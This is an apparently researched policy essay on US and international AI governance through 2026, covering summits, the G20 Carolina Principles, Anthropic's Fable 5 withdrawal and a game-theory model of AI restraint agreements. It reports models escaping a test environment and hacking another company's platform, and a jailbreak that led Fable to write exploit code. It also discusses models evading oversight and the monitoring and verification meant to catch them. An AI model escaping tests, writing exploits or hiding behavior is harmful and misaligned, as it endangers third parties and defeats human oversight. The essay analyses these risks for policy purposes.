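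He also argued that a focus on "safety and speculative risks" entrenches incumbents and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. This was a shrewd argument to make in Delhi, because many governments there cared more about access to AI than about catastrophic risks. In the consultations before the Geneva session, governments were the only group that ranked building their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first.

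Kratsios favored regulating particular uses of AI and particular sectors. He said that the public would not trust AI without "regulatory and non-regulatory policy frameworks," much as Macron had argued in Paris. The national framework he described would protect children, workers and intellectual property and prevent censorship. But he said that AI governance "must be local" because it concerns the needs of particular people.

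Local governance works for many uses of AI. India can decide for itself whether a bank may use a chatbot to refuse a loan, but not how an American company trains the underlying model or whether anyone tests it for a tendency to evade oversight. According to the UN panel's report, the US has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 percent. If all governance is local, those two governments decide how developers build nearly all frontier models, and other governments can decide only how the models are used.

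### What Washington offered instead

The US offered other governments American technology. Kratsios began making this offer at a meeting of Pacific Rim ministers in South Korea in August 2025, two weeks after the AI Action Plan came out. He told them the plan would make the US "the global partner of choice" on AI (Kratsios, 2025, *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting*).

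By the New Delhi summit there was a program behind the pitch. The American AI Exports Program sells the whole "stack," meaning chips, data centers, models and applications. Kratsios announced several additions to it there:

- a National Champions Initiative, to build partner countries' own AI companies into the packages;
- an initiative on standards for AI agents, which industry would lead;
- new financing from American development and export agencies and a World Bank fund;
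- a technology branch of the Peace Corps, whose volunteers would help poorer countries put AI to use in public services.

He called the result "real AI sovereignty" and said of American infrastructure, "They build it; it's yours." A country that owns a data center and runs an open model on it has a good deal of independence. A country that relies on the best American models has much less, because the developers or the US government can cut off access. In June 2026, the government cut off access to two of Anthropic's models.

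The same month, the administration put its position on regulation into a text that other governments could sign, the Declaration on AI Opportunity, also called a joint statement. The US and 34 other countries signed it at a Washington summit of Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to secure supplies of chips, minerals and other things that AI depends on. The separate Pax Silica Declaration deals with supply chains and dates from the initiative's launch in December 2025. The EU signed that declaration during the June summit, as the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced.

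The signatories of the Pax Silica AI declaration committed themselves to "pro-growth policies over strict regulations," as MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarized it. Much of the rest is about business. They agreed to cooperate on energy, minerals and chips, ease cross-border investment, and explore joint exports of AI technology, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reported that Jacob Helberg, the undersecretary of state for economic affairs, called the declaration a shared commitment on AI for the years ahead.

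The mixture makes the signatures hard to interpret. A Gulf state that wants American chips has a strong reason to sign, regardless of its views on regulation. India had already signed a bilateral version in February. Boston Global Forum's *Michael Kratsios at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) quotes that version as promising an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship."

Pax Silica also shows that the administration is willing to set conditions for other countries. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, designed an assurance framework to meet the initiative's requirements. The administration is strict about who gets the technology and whether the supply chain is secure, but it has set no similar requirements for how developers test models for dangerous behavior.

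### The G20 texts

The US held the 2026 presidency of the G20, the group of the largest economies, and used a meeting of ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to take the same approach with a wider group. A White House official said beforehand that Washington would ask members not to create new institutions for governing AI. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, thought the request was effective because it was procedural. The US only had to persuade members not to set up a body that could write rules, rather than persuade them to accept a particular rule. Canada planned to argue for a balance between innovation and public safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia attended the meeting.

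Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that all G20 members had endorsed the Carolina Principles on September 2. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) called the accord a win for the Trump administration and Silicon Valley. The non-binding principles call on governments to regulate AI by sector and avoid new regulatory bodies for it, according to The Star.

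The G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026) commits governments to less than the headlines suggested. In it, ministers ask for policies that "intentionally promote innovation" and for "secure, reliable, trustworthy" use of new technologies. They say governments should apply existing sector rules "where appropriate." They also say new regulation should deal with "novel considerations that existing legal frameworks cannot adequately address" (quoted in Adnkronos' *G20 Ministers Call for Curbing AI Development Regulations*) and fill gaps without duplicating existing protections.

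That exception could be large. Most countries already have a medical device regulator that can deal with an AI system that reads X-rays. But a regulator for a single sector is poorly placed to deal with a general-purpose model that hides its behavior from its developer or copies itself to other machines. Loss of control is a very novel consideration, so a government that wanted to regulate frontier models could cite the Carolina Principles in support, though American officials presumably did not intend this.

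The ministers' main statement also let each government continue what it was already doing, which made agreement easier. In it, the G20 members say only that they aim to build "our own sovereign policy frameworks informed by" the principles. The EU, whose AI Act was already in force, could accept that without repealing anything. In a companion text on AI and prosperity, the G20 (2026) ministers acknowledge "the importance of international cooperation" and cite the G20 AI Principles, which the first Trump administration had welcomed. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026), Lutnick called the agreement "a historic moment of unity."

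Stan noted that in the same week, the chair of the Financial Stability Board told G20 finance ministers that AI-driven cyber risk was the most immediate threat to financial stability. The board is an international body that monitors dangers to the financial system. Its warning is a small example of how such bodies can help governments even when the bodies have no power over companies.

The G20's leaders meet in Miami on December 14 and 15, 2026. Their ministers reached agreement before the most public argument yet about slowing AI down, so that agreement is weak evidence of where the leaders stand now.

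### The slowdown calls and Trump's reply

That argument began on September 12, ten days after the ministers finished, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a coordinated slowdown. He warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft indicated that he agreed.

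Amodei called for the kind of international arrangement that the administration had spent a year opposing. He wanted democratic governments to coordinate safety standards and then negotiate with "authoritarian powers" such as China. He said one company acting alone would not be enough.

David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, replied that if Anthropic's unreleased models were frightening enough, it should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission." Nothing prevented Anthropic from pausing, but Sacks did not address Amodei's reason for wanting others to join, which was that competitors would carry on building the same thing. Sacks's argument about motives was stronger. He pointed out that an AI company could face enormous lawsuits if its product enabled a serious cyberattack, so its wish for a slowdown might not be purely altruistic.

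Trump refused outright. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters, adding that he wanted the US to keep its lead over China. On social media he asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy." He called the warnings a hoax.

His question works against Vance and Sacks's earlier argument about incumbents. If Trump was right that strong regulation could ruin the companies, their request is hard to explain as self-interest and looks more like evidence that they were worried. Industry leaders can misjudge or exaggerate a danger, but Trump did not explain why they would stage a hoax that might bankrupt them.

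On September 22, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the US "totally rejects" any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to China's state news agency, Xinhua (*Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). He said he would not stifle something that would be "bigger than the industrial revolution," and that the US would lead safely and responsibly while watching AI closely through the Department of Justice. That department can prosecute people who misuse AI, but the government's model testers work for the Commerce Department.

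Guterres had warned the same day that people were handing over power to machines, with AI agents "going rogue." His proposal was fairly modest. He wanted the countries that lead in AI to share information about new safety risks, and he wanted a multilateral framework for managing them. Sharing information would not stop anyone from building anything. When the president spoke of a "globalist scheme," he did not distinguish between sharing information and creating a world regulator.

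### China and the countries in between

China has publicly taken nearly the opposite position. At the Security Council debate in September 2025, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu, who spoke just before Kratsios, said it was essential for AI to remain under human control and that the UN should play a central role in governing it. A year later, Gold wrote in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (2026) that Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasted even with the position of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

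CSIS concluded that China sees UN governance as a way to weaken American leadership and win influence among developing countries while the US withdraws. Ma attacked "high fences around a small yard," a reference to US controls on chip exports, and called for an end to "artificially imposed technological barriers." At the vote on the scientific panel, China's representative urged it to treat capacity-building as a "core issue."

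China's support for the UN is therefore weak evidence that it would accept limits on its own frontier models. It has called for AI to be controllable, but it has mostly offered other countries training programs and access. This part of the record doesn't refute the argument that restraint would give China the lead. A deal also remains possible, because other governments can at least press China to honor its public statements that AI must stay under human control.

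China is also building an institution outside the UN. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and a year later 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai. Governments that want a forum on AI now have the one China is setting up and the UN's, which the US called an overreach. If Washington wanted to keep international AI governance from falling under Chinese influence, staying out of the UN's bodies may have made that harder.

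Very few governments have joined the United States in rejecting the UN's work. Only Paraguay voted with it, and Paraguay also endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Close US partners supported the panel. After the vote, the representative of Cyprus welcomed the panel on behalf of the EU and other countries including Australia, Israel, Norway and South Korea, all four of which also belong to Pax Silica.

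These governments evidently see no contradiction in buying American chips, agreeing that regulation should not be excessive, and wanting an international panel to advise them on what might be built with those chips. The administration has found many partners who share its views on growth, but it has had almost no success in persuading them that governments should not discuss the risks together.

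## How the US government came to hold back models itself

While the administration was urging other governments not to restrict AI, it began restricting American models. In June 2026 it forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and it got OpenAI to delay the full release of a model.

The change began in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws in software that the company kept it from the public. Such a model can help defenders fix flaws, but it can also help attackers break in. By early May the White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

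On May 21, Trump pulled a draft executive order, reportedly because he thought it would hurt American companies competing with China. The draft would have asked developers to share models with the government for up to 90 days before release, according to Arnold & Porter (2026). Less than two weeks later, he signed a version that still asked developers to share models before release, but for no more than 30 days (PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026)).

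### The executive order of June 2

Most of Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is about defending computer systems. Section 3 deals with frontier models and sets out a process with four steps:

1. Officials develop classified tests of how capable AI models are at cyber operations.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, consults other officials and decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models."
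3. A developer may ask whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days.
4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners," such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early.

Under the order, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public could wait longer than that. News reports usually described the 30 days as a period before public release.

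Trump also wrote that nothing in the section authorized a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security, a legal site, argued that he would have needed statutory authority to create one, and he cited none.

The new process only partly resembled the Biden requirement that Trump had revoked, though PPC Land wrote that it closely mirrored it. Biden required developers to report their test results but did not ask for the models themselves. Trump asked for the models, but taking part was voluntary. His order also covered fewer dangers than Biden's, which had included weapons of mass destruction and the evasion of human control as well as hacking. Trump's order would not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but inclined to deceive its developers.

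### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted organizations for defensive work.

Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barring it from giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model without a license. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Newstimes (2026). The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched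 both models off for everyone.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company, in confidence, that it now needs an export license. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) lists the two powers he cited. One is a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule against exports that might be diverted to the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

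The letter came closest to stating a danger in that rule, but it did not say what a foreign intelligence service might do with the models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same day, said officials had told the company about a possible jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that researchers at Amazon had found prompts that got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the exploit code, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had not exposed any of the abilities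 that made Mythos unusual.

Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, though it also reported that CAISI, the government's own testing body, had found the safeguards extraordinarily strong. Officials still had some reason to worry, because Fable was the same model as Mythos with more safeguards. A broader jailbreak could have given the public abilities that Anthropic thought too dangerous to release, and Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find one. But its objection was strong. If one narrow jailbreak justifies withdrawing a model, no developer could release any model, because every current safeguard has such weaknesses.

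### Whether access to a model is an export

The legal case for treating access to Fable as an export was weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that letting a foreigner in the United States see controlled technology can legally count as exporting it to that person's home country. But a Fable user only gets answers to questions, and never receives the model's weights or source code. According to Mayer Brown, the Commerce Department had said in opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power.

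The government's best counterargument is based on distillation, in which a rival developer asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this. According to the essay in the Harvard Law Review, however, export rules don't count technology as released merely because someone could extract it. For example, the rules exempt the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

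In a letter on June 18, members of the House asked the department for the factual basis of the military-intelligence risk (Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026)). A customer with employees in Canada sued five days later. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global (2026)).

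### The terms of return

On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners," saying that the company's work with the government had brought "significant progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). He lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable was publicly available again the next day.

According to DW, which cited a letter seen by Reuters, Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on procedures for these and future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane pointed out that Lutnick gave no criteria for reimposing them and set no standard for other companies. Anthropic also promised officials early access to models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for testing.

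The technical repair took less than three weeks. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, and reported that the classifier blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time. It also made Fable refuse harmless programming requests more often. This is good evidence that ordinary engineering can fix some problems quickly, but the engineers knew exactly what behavior to block. They would not have known that if the model had been hiding something from them.

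### GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone, but on the day Lutnick partly cleared Mythos, it introduced the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" and said the government had requested it. PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*, citing Politico, named the White House science office and the Office of the National Cyber Director as the offices involved. OpenAI complied but said it did not think such a process should become "the long-term default," as quoted by the risk analysis firm RANE (2026). On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

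The GPT-5.6 delay helps show whether the government's feud with Anthropic led to Fable's withdrawal. Months earlier, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist (teiss, carrying a Reuters report). A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* therefore suspected that the withdrawal had more to do with the feud than with the model. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took the treatment of OpenAI as evidence that the policy reached beyond Anthropic. That seems right, though the feud may still explain why officials threatened Anthropic with prosecution but only asked OpenAI for a delay. Fable was also already public, so officials could no longer ask Anthropic to delay it.

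### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework in early August and described it to selected companies on August 4. They did not publish it, so what outsiders know comes mainly from people at those meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models, which developers run on their own systems, if the models have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition, and it excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. During the review, developers would limit employees' access to a model, keep it in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it.

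Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House declined to comment on its reasons for secrecy. There is a good case for keeping the cyber tests secret, since a published test could show attackers what to aim for and let developers train their models to pass. It is much harder to see why the definitions or the procedure should be secret. Semafor reported that industry feared companies outside the meetings would not volunteer for a process they knew little about. In November The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information on the framework.

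### Whether this amounts to licensing

Adam Conner (2026) called the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, which the legal site Lawfare published in October. Conner works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that published his full argument as *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He wrote that no single step created a license, but that the administration now decided what standards the most powerful models must meet, who could use them early, and when the public could have them. Developers could refuse to take part only in theory, because they had seen what happened to Anthropic.

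Some people who usually want less regulation agreed. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said the June 2 order had really set up an involuntary preapproval system. Adam Thierer of R Street, the think tank that had praised Vance's Paris speech, told Semafor that the process was shaping up to be "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's.

Before Conner wrote, the administration had already said that the process is voluntary and that the order explicitly rules out licensing. In a social media post quoted by the law firm King & Spalding, the White House said it was not overseeing AI models at all, because such "government overreach" would chill free speech and innovation. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, defended the controls on Anthropic more directly, with much the same argument that safety advocates had been making for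 years. It wrote that the government could not compromise on Americans' safety "so that companies can improve their bottom line."

Conner has the stronger case on leading American developers of closed models. The June 12 letter explicitly imposed a license requirement, and a company that has watched a competitor lose its best product in an afternoon is not entirely free to refuse a request. His description fits other developers less well, since companies with weaker or open models appear not to need approval. The holds were also short, lasting 18 days for Fable and 12 for GPT-5.6.

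Conner wants Congress to let presidents restrict a dangerous model temporarily, with disclosure and court review. Anthropic likewise said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process set out in law. Without such a process, Conner warned, an administration could secretly give its own party early access to a new model before an election.

### The September accord and the bills in Congress

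On September 29, a little over two weeks after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed what Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is his preferred term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*). The companies agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Some audits are to be independent, and the controls are partly for monitoring what models can do (Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

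"They're going to be policing each other," Trump told reporters, as quoted in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). Vance was suspicious of incumbents who ask for safety rules, and if other officials shared that suspicion, it was strange to rely on a group of the largest companies to police each other. The accord resembles the promises that companies made at Seoul in 2024, which were also voluntary. The White House was considering giving the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

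Members of Congress have put forward three proposals that, unlike the accord, would give the government legal powers. None is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, from December 2026, reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would give the government that power to block models, but it sets no binding federal safety standards for developers to meet.
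- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

Liability for unintended actions goes beyond anything the administration has done, because it applies when no user meant any harm.

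### What officials were afraid of

The reasons officials gave in June all concerned people misusing AI, above all foreigners. The executive order's only test is for cyber capabilities, and its section on crime directs prosecutors to pursue anyone who uses AI to break into computers. According to the America First Policy Institute, officials worried that military intelligence users in "China, Russia, or other countries of concern" might deploy Anthropic's models.

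The June 12 letter did not fit any of these fears very well. It barred Canadians and Germans as well as Russians, which was too broad if the worry was hostile intelligence services. It also let American citizens keep using Fable, so it did nothing to stop American criminals. The jailbreak would have worked for any user, so officials probably feared misuse in general and used a power over foreigners because it was the only one they had.

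Officials could do all this while still assuming that AI is a tool. Giving a powerful model to trusted partners first applies that assumption directly. The administration did change its innovation-first position, because it now accepted the drawbacks of restricting a product when it thought the product might reach the wrong hands, though it still put no limit on what a company could build.

Developers could lose control of a model before it reaches any customer. In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them an unreleased prototype, had broken out of a test environment and hacked into another company's platform. Two weeks later, officials presenting the framework encouraged companies to share models as close to release as possible, according to Axios. A review at that stage comes too late to catch a model that escapes during its developer's own testing. The framework's secret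 parts may deal with such behavior, and the phrase "national security risks" is broad enough to include it. The accord came somewhat closer to addressing control. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters at the White House that the public needed confidence that the technology "works as intended," as paraphrased by Open Magazine. But a day later Vance dismissed fears of Skynet.

### Models built abroad or released openly

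National controls can affect users worldwide when American companies run the leading models on their own systems. One letter to one company cut off access to Fable in every country within hours, which no international body could have done. But other governments had no say. On June 1, the European Commission confirmed a deal with Anthropic for access to Mythos, according to PPC Land. Eleven days later, the Commerce Department barred all foreigners from the newer Mythos 5. In August, it was still unclear whether allied governments could count as trusted partners.

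This method fails for open models, because nobody can recall the copies. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argued that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate open models. The administration also likes open models. Kyle Chan of Brookings said it seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition.

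Many of the best open models are Chinese, and their developers have no reason to seek Washington's approval. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) lists alternatives that officials have considered: cutting Chinese developers off from American technology, advising Americans against using Chinese models, and making American companies that host those models liable for security breaches. These measures might protect American users, but they wouldn't stop a criminal in a third country from downloading a Chinese model and using it against an American hospital.

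If Kimi K2.7 could write the same exploit code as Fable, as Anthropic's tests suggested, withdrawing Fable did not keep that code from anyone who wanted it. The Mythos-level abilities that Fable's safeguards restricted were a better reason for holding it back, but the law firm Paul, Weiss expected other models to match those too.

Holding back a model can still be useful because it gains time. If hospitals and banks use a new model to repair their software before attackers get anything similar, the repairs will keep protecting them when foreign models catch up. That is the best argument for acting alone, and it works for cyberattacks without any agreement with China. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that Trump announced the accord while rejecting calls to work with Beijing on AI safety. A head start gives much less protection against a foreign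 model that its own developers cannot control, because Washington could not test that model before its release or order anyone to switch it off.

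## When refusing international limits is the better choice: a worked model

An agreement with China could cover AI models that Washington cannot restrict on its own. Whether a government should join one depends on how dangerous AI is, what the government would give up by restraining its own AI development, and whether the other side would comply. A simple model can show how these factors trade off, using numbers chosen for illustration rather than estimated.

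### The choice

Suppose a state can either refuse or join a binding agreement with one rival to limit frontier AI. If it refuses, neither country holds back. Six quantities matter:

- *k*, the benefits the state gives up by restraining itself;
- *q*, the chance that the rival complies;
- *R*, the state's loss if the rival cheats and takes the lead;
- *D*, the loss if people lose control of AI;
- *p*, the chance of losing control without mutual restraint;
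- *s*, the chance of losing control with it.

A state that refuses keeps *k*, and its expected loss is *pD*. A state that joins gives up *k* whether or not the rival complies. If the rival complies, the expected loss from a control failure falls to *sD*. If the rival cheats, the state also loses *R*, and the chance of a control failure stays at *p* because the rival is still racing. The expected loss from joining is therefore *k* + *qsD* + (1 − *q*)(*R* + *pD*).

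Refusing is better when *pD* is smaller than that sum. Subtracting the *pD* terms and rearranging gives:

*k* + (1 − *q*)*R* > *q*(*p* − *s*)*D*

The left side is the downside of joining, including the risk that the rival cheats. The right side is the benefit, which the state gets only if the rival complies.

Now let *k* be 10, *R* 50 and *D* 1,000, so that losing control is twenty times as bad as falling behind. If the rival is as likely to cheat as to comply, joining carries an expected loss of 10 + 25 = 35. Each percentage point of risk avoided is worth 10, but only if the rival complies, so its expected value is 5. Joining is therefore the better choice only if restraint cuts the risk by more than 7 percentage points. The table gives the same calculation for other values.

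| Chance that the rival complies | Cut in risk needed if the rival's lead costs 50 | Cut needed if it costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55 points | impossible |
| 0.5 | 7 points | impossible |
| 0.9 | about 1.7 points | about 12 points |

The last column is for a government that thinks a rival's lead would be as bad as losing control of AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compare this attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that it could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control. By contrast, when Manhattan Project scientists worried that the first atomic device might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million.

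### Refusing without believing that AI is controllable

If people could control AI completely, *p* would be zero and an agreement would have no risk to reduce. Refusing would then be better whenever restraint had any drawback. Full controllability is therefore sufficient to justify refusal, but not necessary. If the rival has only a 10 percent chance of complying, the state in the example should refuse even if AI has a 50 percent chance of escaping control and the agreement would remove that risk. A government could also refuse because it thinks restraint would not help. If the chance of losing control is 30 percent with or without a pause, joining would not reduce that risk even if the rival complied.

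So an official can take loss of control very seriously and still make the rival argument, as Vance seemed to do with Douthat. But the argument holds only if there is considerable doubt that the rival would comply. If restraint would cut the risk by 10 points, joining is the better choice once the chance of compliance is above 40 percent. Someone as unsure about China as Vance said he was might put that chance at 50 percent, and should then refuse only if restraint would cut the risk by less than 7 points. Whether restraint would cut it by more depends on the evidence about control.

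The model is little help with the Paris declaration, because the declaration limits nobody and both sides of the inequality are therefore close to zero. The wording of the text or the fear of setting a precedent can then easily decide whether a country signs. The same is true of joining an expert panel or sharing information about new risks. The rival argument is a reason to oppose such measures only if they are likely to lead to binding limits later, so it does not support rejecting global governance of AI as completely as Kratsios did.

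### Verification

Making cheating easier to catch would weaken the rival argument. In the example, inspections that raised the chance of compliance from 0.5 to 0.9 would lower the necessary cut in risk from 7 points to 1.7. Early detection also limits the damage from cheating, since a state that finds out quickly can restart its own program before it falls far behind. If this halved *R*, the necessary cut would drop from 7 points to 4.5, even if the rival were no more likely to comply.

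Experts disagree about how well verification would work. Hendrycks and colleagues think a moratorium without it would be "toothless," because each side would fear the other's secret work and keep working on its own AI. They also doubt that militaries would give up the abilities most likely to trigger a pause, such as hacking. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) adds that developers build advanced AI inside commercial clouds, where outsiders find it much harder to monitor than nuclear weapons.

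Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed because its military and civilian uses are nearly indistinguishable. They are more hopeful about an agreement that covers only superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. Building it would probably take enormous data centers that other countries could easily observe, and whistleblowers, auditors and monitoring features on chips could provide further evidence. They concede that violations would be harder to detect if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power.

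Verification does not have to be perfect to deter cheating. In an example from Gan (2026), *Agreements Have a Clock*, a country gets a payoff of 2.5 from mutual restraint, 3.2 from a secret advance that succeeds and 1.0 from an open race. If the other side detects the cheating in time, it restarts its own program and both countries race. A 32 percent chance of being caught in time makes cheating no better than complying, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. Many governments would find this uncomfortable, because a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. Gan points out that lowering that success rate would take more monitoring.

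Gan's more worrying result is that a country that starts cheating later in a pause catches up faster, because computing power keeps growing. In his example, a rival that starts cheating when the pause begins needs 12 months to catch the leader, but one that starts two years later needs less than 6. Monitoring has to become stricter to compensate, and after about 19 months it costs more than the agreement is worth to the two countries. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to about 32 months. These time limits depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, but the mechanism is plausible, and it is a serious problem for anyone who wants a pause of many years.

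In Gan's simulation of a pause, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race and 27 percent if both first pause for 12 months while safety research continues. In the example above, a cut that large would make joining worthwhile if the rival had just over a 10 percent chance of complying. But Gan fitted the risk to a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2040*, so these figures are assumptions about the danger, not evidence of it.

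### How a race affects the danger

The chance of losing control is fixed in the worked model, but a race can raise it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how this could happen, using a second model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and decides how many precautions to take. A team's score is its skill minus its precautions, and the highest score wins. The fewer precautions the winner took, the more likely a disaster. The teams also have a level of enmity, which measures how much they mind losing. At the highest level, a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

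Suppose skill and corner-cutting matter about equally, and nobody knows how skilled any team is. The formula then gives a 50 percent chance of disaster for two teams with the highest enmity, and 80 percent for five such teams. For two teams that mind losing only half as much, the chance falls to zero. Armstrong and colleagues mention agreements only briefly and do not model them, but their result is a good reason to think that mutual restraint could greatly reduce the risk by removing the incentive to skimp on precautions.

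In the model, information can also make a race more dangerous. If the two enemies know each other's skill, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to about 67 percent, because a leader with a competitor close behind takes more risks. This complicates verification, since inspectors checking a rival's compliance may also learn how advanced it is. If the agreement then collapsed, both countries would return to the race knowing more about each other.

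Katzke and Futerman criticize the rival argument on its own terms. They say a race to superintelligence makes sense only if the winner gains a decisive military advantage. But a system that could overwhelm any army could also destroy its own developer if it escaped control. And a country would probably get such an advantage only from a very sudden leap in capability, which would leave little time to work out how to control the system. In the model, anyone who claims that *R* is enormous should accept that *D* is enormous too, and that *p* is probably high.

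This is a strong reply to people who want to race for superintelligence, but a weaker one to officials who see AI as a normal technology and fear that falling behind would give China ordinary economic and military advantages. The loss to the US could be considerable even if no AI system were powerful enough to overthrow its owner. Katzke and Futerman distinguish a general technological lead from a race to superintelligence, and a government could seek the first while agreeing to give up the second.

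They call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does but will race if it expects the other to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing no matter what the other does. They give each state a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, they appear to give it 2 and the other 0. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too.

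They also describe how a government could persuade itself to race. Suppose it sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it does not. If it thinks both outcomes are equally bad, it will build. If verification lowered its estimate of the chance that China will build one to below 10 percent, it would choose not to.

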